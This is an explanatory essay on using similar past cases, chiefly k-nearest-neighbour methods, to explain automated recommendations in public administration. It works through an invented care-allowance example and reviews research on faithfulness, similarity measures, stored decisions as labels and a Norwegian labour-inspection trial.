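# Similar past cases as explanations for automated recommendations in public administration

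## What it means to explain a recommendation by similar past cases

Public authorities decide many applications for benefits, permits, care and housing, and some use software that recommends an outcome to the official handling the file. The software can justify a recommendation by showing the official a few similar earlier applications and what the authority decided in each. These come from a *case base*, a store where each entry holds the facts of one past case and its *recorded decision* (researchers also say "label"). The application that needs a recommendation is the *query case*. Its *neighbours* are the past cases that the software retrieves as the most similar to it.

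The main alternative to explaining a recommendation by similar past cases is a formula fitted to past data. Advocates of explanation by cases expect people to find a few real cases easier to check and dispute than the formula's numbers. That is plausible, but it depends on the cases being relevant and properly decided.

### A care allowance application

In an invented example, a town pays a care allowance to residents who need help at home. More hours of care, a lower income and living alone each favour a grant, and officials weigh these facts together because there is no fixed threshold. A new applicant, Q, needs 14 hours of care a week, has an income of 1,500 euros a month and lives alone. The case base holds seven earlier applications.

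| Case | Hours of care a week | Income a month (euros) | Household | Recorded decision | Distance from Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 14 | 1,500 | alone | none yet | – |
| A | 14 | 1,450 | alone | refused | 0.1 |
| B | 12 | 1,500 | alone | refused | 0.2 |
| C | 15 | 1,600 | alone | granted | 0.3 |
| D | 16 | 1,400 | alone | refused | 0.4 |
| E | 14 | 1,500 | shared | granted | 0.5 |
| F | 17 | 1,650 | alone | granted | 0.6 |
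| G | 10 | 1,350 | alone | refused | 0.7 |

The last column comes from a *similarity measure*, a rule that turns the differences between two cases into one number. The town's rule divides the difference in hours by 10 and the difference in income by 500, adds the results, and adds another 0.5 if only one of the applicants lives alone. Case C needs one hour more than Q (0.1) and has 100 euros more (0.2), so its distance is 0.3. The rule is a weighted sum of the differences on each feature, which is the basic form that *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020) gives for such a measure. Here five hours of care count for as much as 250 euros or a different household, but someone chose those weights, and the seven cases do not determine them.

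The *k-nearest-neighbour method* (kNN) takes the k most similar past cases and recommends the outcome most of them received. With k set to five, the town's software retrieves cases A, B, C, D and E. Three were refused and two were granted, so it recommends that the official refuse Q. Cunningham and Delany also describe a common variant in which each neighbour's vote is weighted by the inverse of its distance. Case A then has ten votes and case E two, and refusal wins by 17.5 to about 5.3. The recommendation is the same, but an official who saw the weighted score would probably think it much safer than one who saw "3 to 2".

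A *parametric model*, by contrast, predicts from a fixed set of fitted numbers without using individual past cases. For the care allowance, it might multiply hours, income and household by one weight each, add up the results and recommend a grant if the total is above some cut-off. The seven cases would have shaped the weights, but after the fitting the town could delete them without changing any later recommendation. Under kNN, the software could not make a recommendation without the cases.

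Experts can inspect some parametric models. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the Allegheny Family Screening Tool as an example. The tool scores families in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of facts into a probability, so auditors can look at the weights to see which facts raise a score. A regression with thousands of variables can be too complex for anyone to follow, according to the same paper. Still, a fair test of explanation by similar cases also has to compare it with readable formulas.

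kNN still depends on fitted or chosen numbers, although statisticians call it "nonparametric" because it makes few assumptions about the shape of the data. Chen and Shah (2018) point out in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* that someone has to choose which features to compare and how to measure distance, and that a poor choice can make prediction impossible. The 10, the 500 and the 0.5 in the care allowance example are such numbers, and an official who sees only the neighbours does not see them.

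### Case-based reasoning

kNN is the plainest relative of a larger family of methods, *case-based reasoning*, which solves a new problem by finding a similar earlier one and reusing what is known about it. The standard account is by Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, who describe a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. For Q, the software retrieves cases A to E and reuses their outcomes by proposing a refusal. In the revise step somebody tests the proposal and repairs it if it fails. In the retain step the town adds Q, with its outcome, to the case base.

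The second half of the cycle fits a public office less well than the first. Aamodt and Plaza expect a proposed solution to be tested in the real world or judged by a teacher. An engineer soon learns whether a repair has worked, but an official who refuses an allowance may hear nothing more unless the applicant appeals. If the town stores the refusal anyway, Q becomes a neighbour for the next person who lives alone and needs 14 hours, so an untested proposal is treated as experience.

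A row in the table is also not what Aamodt and Plaza would call a typical case, because it is only a list of feature values with a class attached. They expect a case to contain richer information, and they expect the system to adapt an old solution to new circumstances. In the town's office, that might mean a smaller allowance where an earlier applicant received the full one. A real care file would hold a doctor's letter, an assessor's notes and perhaps the reasons for the decision. The row holds only what the similarity measure can compare, so whoever reads it later knows less about case A than the official who decided it did.

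### Origins

Chen and Shah trace the idea of classifying something by its nearest known example to the early eleventh century, when the scholar Alhazen used it in his *Book of Optics* to explain how people recognise what they see. Fix and Hodges began its mathematical analysis in two technical reports in 1951 and 1952. In 1967 Cover and Hart proved that, given enough data, the error rate of the nearest-neighbour rule is at most twice the lowest that any method could achieve. Error here means disagreement with the labels in the data. If those labels are officials' decisions, the guarantee covers how well the method reproduces the decisions, not whether they were right.

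Case-based reasoning came out of research on human memory. In 1982, Roger Schank, at Yale, published a theory of how earlier episodes come to mind and guide people in handling new ones. His colleague Janet Kolodner built CYRUS, which Aamodt and Plaza regard as the first case-based system. It answered questions about the travels and meetings of the former US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance.

Explanation by similar past cases also has roots in law. In the 1980s Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley, at the University of Massachusetts, developed HYPO, a program that generated arguments about trade secrets by citing precedents. In *Compare and Contrast*, Ashley and Rissland (1987) apply it to a dispute in which a manufacturer, Crown, accused a competitor of taking the secrets of a power pack for automatic doors. Crown had itself disclosed those secrets to a few outsiders. HYPO's argument for the competitor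 cited *Midland-Ross*, where a plaintiff who had disclosed its secrets lost. Its response for Crown was that the plaintiff in *Midland-Ross* had told 100 outsiders, many more than Crown had, and it cited *Data General*, where the plaintiff won despite 6,000 disclosures. Its rebuttal for the competitor was that those 6,000 outsiders had agreed to keep the secret, while Crown's had not. The court in the real dispute also relied on *Midland-Ross*, which is encouraging, though this is only one case.

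HYPO compared cases along what its designers called dimensions and did not count votes. Each dimension had a known direction. For example, the more people had learned the secret, the weaker the plaintiff's case. Ashley and Rissland held that in this kind of reasoning "there seldom is one right answer", so the program produced the best argument for each side. A similar program would put case A forward for refusing Q and case C for a grant, list the differences and leave the weighing to the official, whereas kNN does the weighing by arithmetic.

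### Why past cases appeal to public bodies

The most obvious attraction is equal treatment. An authority that treats like cases alike can answer the charge that its decisions are arbitrary, and in many countries the law requires it to do so. A list of neighbours looks like direct evidence of equal treatment, but the principle leaves open which cases count as alike. Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2005), in *Case-based reasoning and law*, observe that the Anglo-American doctrine of precedent requires courts to decide similar cases similarly but "does not say how to determine 'similarity'". They add that similarity can depend on one's viewpoint and on the outcome one wants. Q and E, for example, become less alike the more weight the household is given.

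Past cases also suit the way officials already work. Aamodt and Plaza cite psychological studies in which people, including experts, relied heavily on specific earlier situations when solving problems. In one of their examples, which is close to administration, a financial consultant recalls a company in similar trouble and recommends refusing a loan. In another, a physician is reminded of a recent patient by shared symptoms rather than, say, hair colour. Software that retrieves old files does something an experienced caseworker would recognise, but it can draw on more cases. Its similarity measure determines whether it matches cases on relevant features, such as symptoms, or irrelevant ones, such as hair colour.

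A third attraction is that cases are concrete. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, proposed showing real past cases to people who had to rely on predictions from models too complex to read. They argued that factual evidence persuades suspicious users better than abstract rules do, because in most applications the cases are "undoubtedly true". That assumption is reasonable for one of their examples, a model that predicts blood alcohol levels, because the stored outcome is a physical quantity that an instrument can measure. But a refusal of a care allowance is a judgement that can be mistaken, so it is important to examine exactly what the case base has stored.

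### What a stored outcome can mean

The word "refused" beside case A records an official's decision. Readers can easily take it to mean that the law required a refusal, or that later events showed the applicant could manage without the allowance. Any of these can be true without the others.

The gap between what a body decided and what the law required shows up wherever a higher authority can correct a lower one. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, studied it at the European Court of Human Rights, where a Chamber of seven judges hears most cases and a Grand Chamber of 17 makes the final ruling in a few. Their data on the right to a fair trial included 5,902 Chamber cases and only 191 Grand Chamber cases, so for nearly all disputes nobody knows how the Grand Chamber would have ruled. They trained models to predict Grand Chamber rulings and varied how they treated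 the Chamber judgments. Models that treated those judgments as correct scored slightly below zero on a scale where zero is guesswork and 100 is perfect. Models that used only Grand Chamber cases, weighted to correct for the unusual selection of cases, averaged about 23. The ranking of methods is uncertain because the test set had just 34 Grand Chamber cases and scores varied widely between training sets, but there is stronger evidence that the choice of label changed the models' behaviour.

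A ruling from the highest court is only the closest available proxy for what the law required. Legal theorists disagree about whether the law always contains a single right answer. In the care allowance example, the proxy would be an appeal body's ruling, which would exist only for applicants who appealed.

Records of what happened after a decision are a different kind of record, and they can mislead because the decision often shapes the outcome. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), Steging and Zbiegień examined 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania that recorded whether the defendant appeared in court. Among defendants who had been denied bail, 0.01 per cent failed to appear, because they were in detention. Their records do not show whether they would have come if released. Steging and Zbiegień tried five ways of filling this gap, including copying the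 outcomes of the most similar released defendants, but each relied on an assumption that nobody can verify. The choice of method sometimes affected the predictions more than the choice of model did. Similarly, the town could find out whether applicant B, who was refused the allowance, was still living at home a year later, but it could never observe how B would have fared with the allowance.

Designers of case-based systems have long made part of this distinction. *A General Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Multimodal Case-Based Reasoning Applications* (2025), which connects case-based reasoning with language models that look up documents before answering, defines a case as a problem, a solution and the result of that solution. For the town, the solution is the official's decision and the result is what happened afterwards. The definition does not separately include what the law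 required, so a public body that wants to record this has to add a field. The table above has neither a result nor a legal assessment, so when the software points to three refusals among five neighbours, it reports only what officials decided.

### Operator, affected person and auditor

The operator and the affected person may want quite different things from the same five neighbours. The *operator* is the official who receives the recommendation and decides or advises on the case. Operators use the neighbours, often under time pressure, to judge whether to follow the recommendation or look again. The affected person, here the applicant Q, wants to know why the town refused and whether there is anything to dispute. Nugent and Cunningham noted that much expert knowledge is built into the similarity measure and that novices may not see why a retrieved case is relevant. For example, Q may not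 understand why a difference of 50 euros is trivial, even if an experienced caseworker sees it at once.

An *audit* examines how the system behaves over many cases rather than Q's alone, such as whether it recommends refusal more often for some groups than for others, or how often the majority depends on a single vote. To *contest* is to challenge one decision, with reasons, before someone who can change it. Rystrøm and colleagues treat a citizen's ability to contest a decision and an auditor's ability to inspect a system's logic as separate properties, and a technology can improve one without the other. A formula with three weights gives the auditor something compact to study but gives Q no comparable person to point to. With kNN, Q can argue that the town granted the allowance to someone with no better claim, but the auditor has no list of weights that sums up the system's behaviour and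 must study the case base and the similarity measure together.

The effect of a successful challenge depends on who hears it. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) explains that courts reviewing administrative action generally ask whether the process was correct, not whether the outcome was right. Such a court might set aside the town's refusal because it relied on an irrelevant fact, without finding that Q should receive the allowance. An appeal body that can remake the decision must decide whether Q qualifies, regardless of what the town did in cases A, B and D.

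## Deciding whether the cases make the recommendation or only illustrate it

Suppose the town refuses Q and encloses a list of the five most similar earlier applications, three of them refused and two granted. Q cannot tell from the list how the software used those cases. It may have counted the five decisions and recommended the more common one. The list would then be a *faithful explanation*, because it shows what determined the recommendation. Or the software may have produced its recommendation by another method, such as a formula, and looked up similar cases to go with it, which researchers call *post-hoc examples*. If Q discovered that the town had refused applicant A by mistake, this would undermine a recommendation based on a count but might have no bearing on one based on a formula.

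An explanation can be faithful even if the recommendation is wrong. A list of neighbours that faithfully explains a mistaken refusal still directs a critic to the right records.

### kNN on the recorded facts

The whole decision rule of kNN fits in one line:

$$\text{recommendation}(q)=\arg\max_{c}\sum_{i\in N_k(q)} w_i\,[\,y_i=c\,]$$

Here q is the query case and N_k(q) is the set of its k nearest neighbours. The recorded decision of neighbour i is y_i, and c is a possible outcome, "grant" or "refuse". The square bracket equals 1 if neighbour i received outcome c and 0 otherwise. The weight w_i is 1 in the plain vote and 1 divided by the neighbour's distance from q in the weighted variant. The software adds up the weights for each outcome and recommends the outcome with the largest total.

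An official who has the list can recount the vote and open the file on case A to confirm that the town refused it. If the official also has the similarity measure, they can recompute each distance. But the list alone does not prove that these are the five closest cases. Case F, a grant, is just outside the five at a distance of 0.6, and only someone with access to the whole case base can confirm that it belongs outside them.

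Deleting a case is a simple way to test whether it contributed to the recommendation. If the town deletes case A, case F moves up from sixth place to fifth. The neighbours are then B, C, D, E and F, with three grants and two refusals, so the software recommends a grant.

### A scorecard with examples added afterwards

A parametric model can be as easy to check as kNN. Suppose the town replaces kNN with a published scorecard that gives three points for each weekly hour of care, subtracts one point for every 100 euros of monthly income, and adds five points for living alone. It recommends a grant at 33 points or more. Q gets 42 − 15 + 5 = 32 points, one too few. Anyone can verify this by hand and see that an income of 1,400 euros would have been low enough. A list of five neighbours would not show Q that threshold.

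Suppose the town attaches cases A and D to the refusal as "similar applications that we also refused". Q would still have 32 points if case A were deleted, so case A did not produce the recommendation. Case D is a more awkward example because the town's own scorecard recommends a grant for that applicant, who needed 16 hours, had 1,400 euros and lived alone, which comes to 39 points.

Such contradictions can arise because the similarity measure used to choose the examples has its own weights. The town's measure equates one hour of care with 50 euros of income, whereas the scorecard equates it with 300 euros. If the model were too complex to read, as in the situation Nugent and Cunningham had in mind, someone would have to run it on case D to discover the contradiction.

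Post-hoc examples are still useful. Case D shows that the town once refused a person whom the scorecard would now favour, which both Q and an auditor might want to know. The town could honestly present D as a comparable earlier decision, but not as a reason for refusing Q.

### kNN on a neural representation

Unlike the scorecard and the town's similarity measure, a neural network can use a doctor's letter. It converts the text, layer by layer, into lists of numbers, and the list just before the final output is its internal *representation* of the case. Normally the network's last layer turns this list into a prediction. A designer can instead store the representations of all past cases and run kNN on them. Researchers tried versions of this idea as early as 1999. Su, Li and Lease (2023) tested it on language models in *Wrapper Boxes* and named their approach after the way a transparent method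 "wraps" an opaque network.

The formula for the vote stays the same, and an official can still count the votes and read the five files. The difficulty is knowing what makes two cases "similar". In the town's table, the distance of 0.1 between Q and A stands for 50 euros. In the main networks that Su and colleagues used, a representation consists of about a thousand unnamed numbers. The official could learn that case A is the nearest, but not whether the diagnosis, the income or a turn of phrase in the letter made it so. Testing the similarity measure from outside can narrow this down.

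Treating the neighbours as evidence of consistent treatment is also somewhat circular. Su and colleagues trained their main networks on the labels before storing the representations, and such training tends to move cases with the same label closer together. If all five of Q's neighbours were refusals, that might be partly because the network had learned to place refused applicants near one another. Five refusals would be better evidence if someone had chosen the similarity measure without looking at the outcomes.

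The neighbours explain only the result of the kNN vote. Su and colleagues stress that their wrappers do not imitate the underlying network, so a wrapper and the network can give different results for the same case. If the town kept the network's output as its recommendation and used kNN only to find cases to print beneath it, those cases would again be post-hoc examples.

| | kNN on the recorded facts | Scorecard with added examples | kNN on a neural representation |
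|---|---|---|---|
| What determines the recommendation | Votes of the nearest cases | Points and a cut-off | Votes of the nearest cases |
| What a reader can check | Votes, files and distances | Every step of the score | Votes and files |
| What is hard to check | Whether a nearer case is missing | Why the town chose these weights | Why two cases count as similar |
| Effect of deleting case A | Refusal becomes a grant | None, unless the town refits the weights | A loses its vote but may still shape the representation |

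### What the neighbours cost in accuracy

kNN is usually criticised for predicting less well than a neural network. Su and colleagues tested whether this still holds when kNN uses the network's representation. Their experiments covered three language models published between 2020 and 2022 (BART-large, DeBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large). They ran a decision tree, a clustering method and kNN with five equally weighted neighbours on each model's representations, and compared the results with the model's own predictions.

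One task was to recognise toxic statements in ToxiGen, a collection of short English texts about social groups. Su and colleagues used 9,900 statements that people had rated, about a quarter of them toxic. The other task was to determine whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The pairs came from E-SNLI, which has about 569,000 of them.

With kNN, accuracy on the toxicity task was 0 to 1 percentage point higher than the network's own 81 to 83 per cent. On the sentence pairs, it ranged from 0.1 points higher to 0.8 points lower than the network's 90 to 92 per cent. Across all the wrappers and four performance measures, Su and colleagues report that 12.5 per cent of the differences on the toxicity task were statistically significant, half of them in the wrapper's favour. On the sentence pairs, 27 per cent were significant, and those marked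 in their results are all losses, the largest just under three points. The shares of significant differences assume 48 comparisons per task, but the printed results contain 36, so the exact figures are uncertain.

This is good evidence that the loss is small, but not that there is none. The toxicity test had only 940 statements, so a difference in accuracy had to be roughly 3.5 points to count as significant. Overall accuracy can also hide a change in the kind of mistake. DeBERTa found 74 per cent of the toxic statements on its own but only 68 per cent with kNN, even though overall accuracy rose slightly. If the rarer outcome were "entitled to an allowance", that difference would matter a great deal to a public authority.

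Su and colleagues argue that users rarely notice such small gaps, citing a 1974 rule of thumb that improvements below 5 per cent are not noticeable. That may be true of one person using the software. But an authority that decides 10,000 applications a year would receive 100 more wrong recommendations for every percentage point of accuracy it gave up, and most of the people affected would have no way of noticing.

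Su and colleagues also tested four larger models from 2023 and 2024, each with seven or eight billion parameters, without training them for the tasks. The wrappers clearly beat these models' own answers, probably in part because the wrappers could consult labelled examples. All the models in the study are small and old by 2026 standards, so the figures may not carry over to current models.

A more recent experiment suggests that the result depends heavily on how the network represents the cases. In *GraphNNK*, Bolević, Brajović and colleagues (2026) classified chemical compounds with a neural network, then replaced its last layer with a weighted combination of similar past examples, or neighbours. With the version of the network that had done best on validation data, the neighbours did better than the original last layer, in one comparison by 82.7 to 77.9 per cent. With the version from the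 end of training, they generally did worse. The experiment covered only one dataset, but a town that retrained its network would be unwise to assume that the neighbours remained as accurate as before.

### Cases used and cases shown

An explanation can be unfaithful if the software shows fewer cases than it used. Su and colleagues call an explanation complete if it includes every past case that supported the prediction. The town's software uses five cases, so it can easily show them all. This is harder with other wrappers. At least 20 past cases supported each prediction in the decision tree, and thousands could in the clustering method.

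Showing every case that influenced a recommendation may overwhelm the reader, while showing a selection makes the explanation incomplete. A designer can instead base the recommendation on fewer cases, so that a short list is complete, but this may lower accuracy. For kNN, Su and colleagues found fairly similar results with one, three, five, seven and nine neighbours, which suggests that using few cases did little to reduce accuracy on these two tasks.

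A selection can even contradict the recommendation. Once the town has deleted case A, the five-case vote favours a grant, but two of the three nearest cases, B, C and D, are refusals. Su and colleagues suggest that it may be more intuitive to show the nearest cases whose majority agrees with the prediction, which here are B, C and E. That list would look coherent, but only because it leaves out D, which is nearer to Q than E is. Experiments with people are needed to find out how such a list affects an official's judgement.

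Bolević and colleagues' method partly solves this problem. It starts with 50 candidate neighbours and looks for the weighted mixture that best reproduces the representation of the query case. No neighbour may have a negative weight, and most end up with a weight of zero. The prediction depends only on the few that remain, so the software could show all of them with their weights. This shortens the list without hiding any case that contributes to the prediction, but readers would have to understand why a fairly close neighbour can have a weight of zero.

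### Which cases would have to go

Deleting case A changed the recommendation for Q. Su and colleagues tested this kind of deletion systematically by searching, for each new item, for a set of past cases whose removal would change the prediction. They present the test as a way to support people who contest a decision.

For kNN, the program starts the search by ranking all the stored cases by their distance from the new one. It removes the nearest case whose label agrees with the prediction, brings the next case into the nearest five, and counts their votes again. It repeats this until the prediction changes. The search requires no retraining and took less than a second per item.

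For Q, the program would stop after removing A, but removing B or D instead would have had the same effect. A grant needs three of the five places, so at most two refusals can be closer to Q than the third-nearest grant, F, and A, B and D all are. The test therefore does not identify A as the faulty record. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the set their search finds may not be the smallest possible or the only one.

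The answer also depends on how the votes are counted. If the town weights each vote by the inverse of its distance, refusal still wins by 7.5 to 7.0 after A is deleted. The town would also have to delete B or D for the software to recommend a grant.

For every test item in the experiment, kNN using DeBERTa's representation found a set of cases whose removal changed the prediction. The median size was 211 cases for the toxicity task and 77.5 for the sentence pairs. The perfect success rate is to be expected, because removing cases that agree with the prediction must eventually let another label win, provided the case base has a few cases with other labels.

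The sizes are more informative. A set of 211 is about 3 per cent of the 6,980 stored statements, while 77.5 is about one in 7,000 of the stored sentence pairs. Su and colleagues point out that a large set can mean a robust prediction, since a few bad records could not have decided it, but that it also makes an audit harder. An applicant can investigate one doubtful refusal, and an appeal body might take an interest in it, but hardly anyone could investigate 211. A prediction that would survive the deletion of a few records can also still be wrong if the records share an error, as they would if the town had applied the same unlawful rule in all 211 cases.

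For comparison, Su and colleagues ran two existing search methods on logistic regression, a parametric model. The search is harder there because past cases affect the model only through its fitted weights. One of the methods uses influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if certain cases were missing from the training data. Each method found a set whose removal actually changed the prediction for about 27 per cent of the items in the toxicity task, but for less than 1 per cent of the sentence pairs. Su and colleagues suspect that the uneven labels caused problems in the toxicity task, and note that the methods were designed for problems with two outcomes, while the sentence pairs have three.

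These failures are evidence about tracing a fitted formula back to its training data, but not much evidence about whether people can contest the formula. With the town's scorecard, Q can dispute the recorded income or argue that three points for an hour of care is too few, without knowing which old cases shaped the weights.

### Removing a vote without removing its influence

Su and colleagues held the representation fixed throughout the removal test. Their network had already learned from all the training cases, including those that the program then removed. For Q, the test would show what happens if case A loses its vote, but not what would have happened if the town had never recorded case A. To find that out, the town would have to retrain the network without case A, which might change all the distances.

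In *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem for images by training a network only on abstract shapes and textures generated by small computer programs. The system used real photographs only as stored cases for a kNN vote, so deleting a photograph removed everything it had contributed. When they tested the effect of removing each stored photograph separately, fewer than 0.6 per cent of the photographs changed any prediction in the test set.

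The separation lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The system was right 38 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a network trained on other real photographs and 69 per cent for one trained on ImageNet itself. On three specialised collections, of flowers, birds and food, the system did better than the network trained on other photographs. A town could try something similar with a language model never trained on the town's files, but it is unknown whether the resulting neighbours would be any good for care applications.

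Su and colleagues did not test their explanations, the neighbours and the removal sets, on people either, so their study establishes which cases determined a prediction but not whether officials or applicants can use that information. They mention earlier studies in which people preferred other kinds of explanation, but object that none of the case-based systems in those studies gave faithful explanations. The objection is fair, but people cannot tell from a list of cases whether it is faithful, so they might not have reacted differently to a faithful list.

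### A field study in Norway

The Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority, Arbeidstilsynet, has tried a case-based method in real inspections. Its inspectors visit workplaces with a checklist of questions on topics such as contracts, working hours and safety, and the software in the trial recommended which questions to ask. The stakes are lower than in a recommendation to refuse an allowance, because the inspector still has to establish whether the employer has broken a rule.

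*Creating Dynamic Checklists via Bayesian Case-Based Reasoning* (Flogard, Mengshoel and Bach, 2022) describes the method. Each past case is one question put to one workplace, together with the answer. The software estimates how likely the question is to uncover a violation in a given industry and location. If inspectors found v violations in n earlier checks, the estimate is (v + 1) / (n + 6). Three violations in four checks give 40 per cent instead of 75, so a few striking results cannot dominate. The software then retrieves cases from similar workplaces with high estimates and puts their questions on the checklist. As the inspector fills in answers, the software updates the estimates and may suggest further questions.

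Flogard, Mengshoel and colleagues reported on the trial in *Creating Explainable Dynamic Checklists via Machine Learning to Ensure Decent Working Environment* (2023). Seven inspectors volunteered and chose which workplaces to inspect. Between March and October 2022, they carried out 69 inspections with the new checklists and 171 with the authority's ordinary ones.

Across all industries, the inspectors found an average of 6.02 violations per inspection with the new checklists and 3.70 with the old ones, an increase of 63 per cent. That figure is misleading. Nearly half of the inspections with the new checklists took place in accommodation and food, where inspectors find the most violations anyway, while most of those with the old checklists were in construction. Flogard and colleagues recognise the problem and also report the industries separately:

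| Industry | Violations per inspection, new checklists | Violations per inspection, ordinary checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodation and food | 9.03 | 7.50 |
| Construction | 2.94 | 2.88 |
| Other industries | 3.53 | 2.78 |

In accommodation and food, the increase was about 20 per cent. Flogard and colleagues call it significant, but the margins they give (0.52 and 0.86) appear to be standard errors, in which case the difference could fairly easily be due to chance. The share of questions that uncovered a violation, which is firmer evidence, rose from 42 to 53 per cent in that industry and by smaller amounts elsewhere. In construction, the improvement came mainly from shorter checklists.

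Even so, the inspectors were volunteers, they knew which checklist they were using, and nobody assigned workplaces to the two groups at random. The results are encouraging for the checklists, but a sceptic could reasonably ask for a larger, randomised trial.

The trial offers much less evidence about explanation by past cases, because the inspectors did not see any. The software showed them the estimated probability for each question when they opened the checklist as a spreadsheet. A system can therefore use past cases to make its recommendations but explain them with numbers. When the software suggested an additional question, it displayed the earlier answer that had contributed most to the suggestion. In interviews the inspectors called both kinds of explanation helpful, but they also wanted to know why certain questions were not on the list, which neither kind explained.

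The trial also did not compare cases with a parametric model, since experts had written the ordinary checklists. Flogard, Mengshoel and Bach had earlier compared their method with logistic regression and a neural network, but only on stored data, and nobody tested those two models in the field. Counting only questions with a recorded answer, 32 per cent of the case-based method's questions uncovered a violation, against 25 per cent for logistic regression and 26 per cent for the neural network.

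The field results are a reason to be careful with such comparisons. The new checklists' precision, the share of questions that uncover a violation, was lower in the field than in cross-validation, which tests a method on past data it did not learn from. In cross-validation, it was 0.32 on questions with recorded answers and 0.50 when the researchers estimated the missing answers. In the field, it was 0.24 after Flogard and colleagues adjusted for the mix of industries. The ordinary checklists' precision was almost the same on the stored data (0.18) as in the field (0.17).

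Flogard and colleagues suggest that the way inspectors use a checklist may explain the gap. Missing answers are another likely cause. Most questions on a new checklist had never been put to that workplace, so they had no recorded answer, and the rest were questions an inspector had once thought worth asking. The new checklists still outperformed the ordinary ones in every comparison, but by 7 points in the field rather than the 14 or 32 estimated from the stored data. Flogard's doctoral thesis, *Improving Labour Inspection Efficiency via Machine Learning* (2024), repeats the warning that cross-validation may not reflect performance in the field.

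At the time of the study, the authority planned to develop the prototype into a national system to replace its 369 ordinary checklists. It is unclear whether this has happened. Arbeidstilsynet's (2025) statistics for 2014 to 2024 still refer to topics on "fixed checklists". *Årsrapport 2025*, its annual report published in March 2026, describes growing use of machine learning in casework and guidance, a chatbot in 12 languages and a digital tool for checking working hours. The chapter on digitalisation and AI does not mention the dynamic checklists. It describes a survey of the authority's existing AI projects, which is to lead to recommendations on tools and updated guidelines.

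The authority does use predictions for a different purpose, to help it choose which businesses to visit. An index estimates the risk of violations from facts such as a firm's finances, size, industry and earlier inspections (Arbeidstilsynet, 2024).

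## Choosing how similarity is measured

When the town's software counts the votes of five past cases, those cases faithfully explain its recommendation to refuse Q. But which five cases are nearest depends on the similarity measure the town chose, and another measure can produce a different recommendation from the same seven records.

The town adds 0.5 to the distance when only one of two applicants lives alone. If it cut this penalty to 0.05, case E, which matches Q on everything except the household, would be at a distance of 0.05 and would replace case A, at 0.1, as the nearest case. If the software uses only the nearest case, its recommendation would change from refusal to grant. With five neighbours, the plain vote would stay at three to two for refusal, because the same five cases would still be the nearest. But if the software weights each vote by the inverse of the distance, a grant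 would now win by about 23.3 to 17.5.

The right penalty depends on how much having another person in the home should count against an applicant, which is a question of law and policy. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls the similarity of two people an "essentially contested construct", because people can understand it in several ways depending on the context.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, argued that similarity measures should be public and open to discussion. They expected that a regulator would typically impose the measure or a civil rights organisation would propose it. Their definition of fairness depends on it:

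$$D(M(x),M(y))\le d(x,y)$$

Here d(x, y) is the distance between people x and y, M(x) is the set of probabilities of each outcome for x, and D measures how much two such sets differ. People who are close together must therefore have nearly the same chance of each outcome.

kNN does not guarantee this. Take an applicant who lives alone, needs 15 hours of care and has 1,550 euros a month. Under the town's original measure, this person is only 0.2 away from Q. With k set to one, however, the software recommends a grant because case C is nearest, while it recommends refusing Q because of case A. The difference between a certain grant and a certain refusal is 1, far more than 0.2.

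### Units, categories and weights

Choices that look purely technical can change how much each feature counts in a similarity measure. If the town added up raw differences in hours and euros, a gap of 50 euros would count as much as 50 hours of care, and income would almost entirely determine which cases counted as similar. A common remedy, used in *KLEOR* (Cummins and Bridge, 2006), is to divide each difference by the range of values allowed for that feature. If the town's form allows up to 40 hours and 4,000 euros, one hour counts as much as 100 euros. If the town later raises the income limit to 8,000 euros, one hour counts as much as 200 euros, although nobody has decided that income should matter less.

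Equal weights are not neutral either. In the same formula, any two different categories count as completely different. Unless the town gave the household a lower weight, whether someone lives alone would matter as much as 40 hours of care, and case E would drop from fifth place to last.

Categories can also have an order. *Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval* (Bridge and Cummins, 2005) discusses data on drinkers whose last meal was nothing, a snack, lunch or a full meal. A measure that checks only whether two answers are equal treats a snack and a full meal as equally different from nothing. If the measure uses the order, nothing and a snack have a similarity of two thirds, and nothing and lunch one third. The town could similarly distinguish between living alone, living with someone too frail to help and living with someone who can help.

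Features may also interact. A housemate might easily cover two hours of care a week but not 14, and a measure that adds up separate differences cannot represent this. In *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier (2020) argues that standard distances usually fail to capture such interactions or the unequal importance of features. A more complex measure could capture them, but Hüllermeier warns that people are unlikely to accept a similar case as an explanation if they cannot understand why it counts as similar.

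Chen and Shah recommend looking for faults in a similarity measure by taking cases that the method predicts wrongly and checking why their neighbours have the wrong labels. This often suggests better features or a better distance function. But the town's labels are officials' decisions, so tuning the weights until these errors disappear would make the measure reproduce the officials' habits, including any bias.

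### Applicants without close neighbours

kNN always finds k neighbours, however far away they are. Suppose someone who lives alone needs 30 hours of care and has only 900 euros a month. This person has a stronger claim than anyone in the town's table. The five nearest cases are D, A, F, C and G, at distances from 2.4 to 2.9. Three of them are refusals, so the software recommends a refusal.

The town could set a maximum distance beyond which the software makes no recommendation. This would be a sensible precaution, but the town would have to choose that limit too, because the data do not determine it. Hüllermeier asks "How similar is similar?" and points out that there is often no fixed scale for judging distances.

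Recording more facts can make close neighbours rarer. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, described 2,893 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding by nine facts, each with a limited number of possible values. The patients still had 669 different combinations of values, and most combinations belonged to only a few patients.

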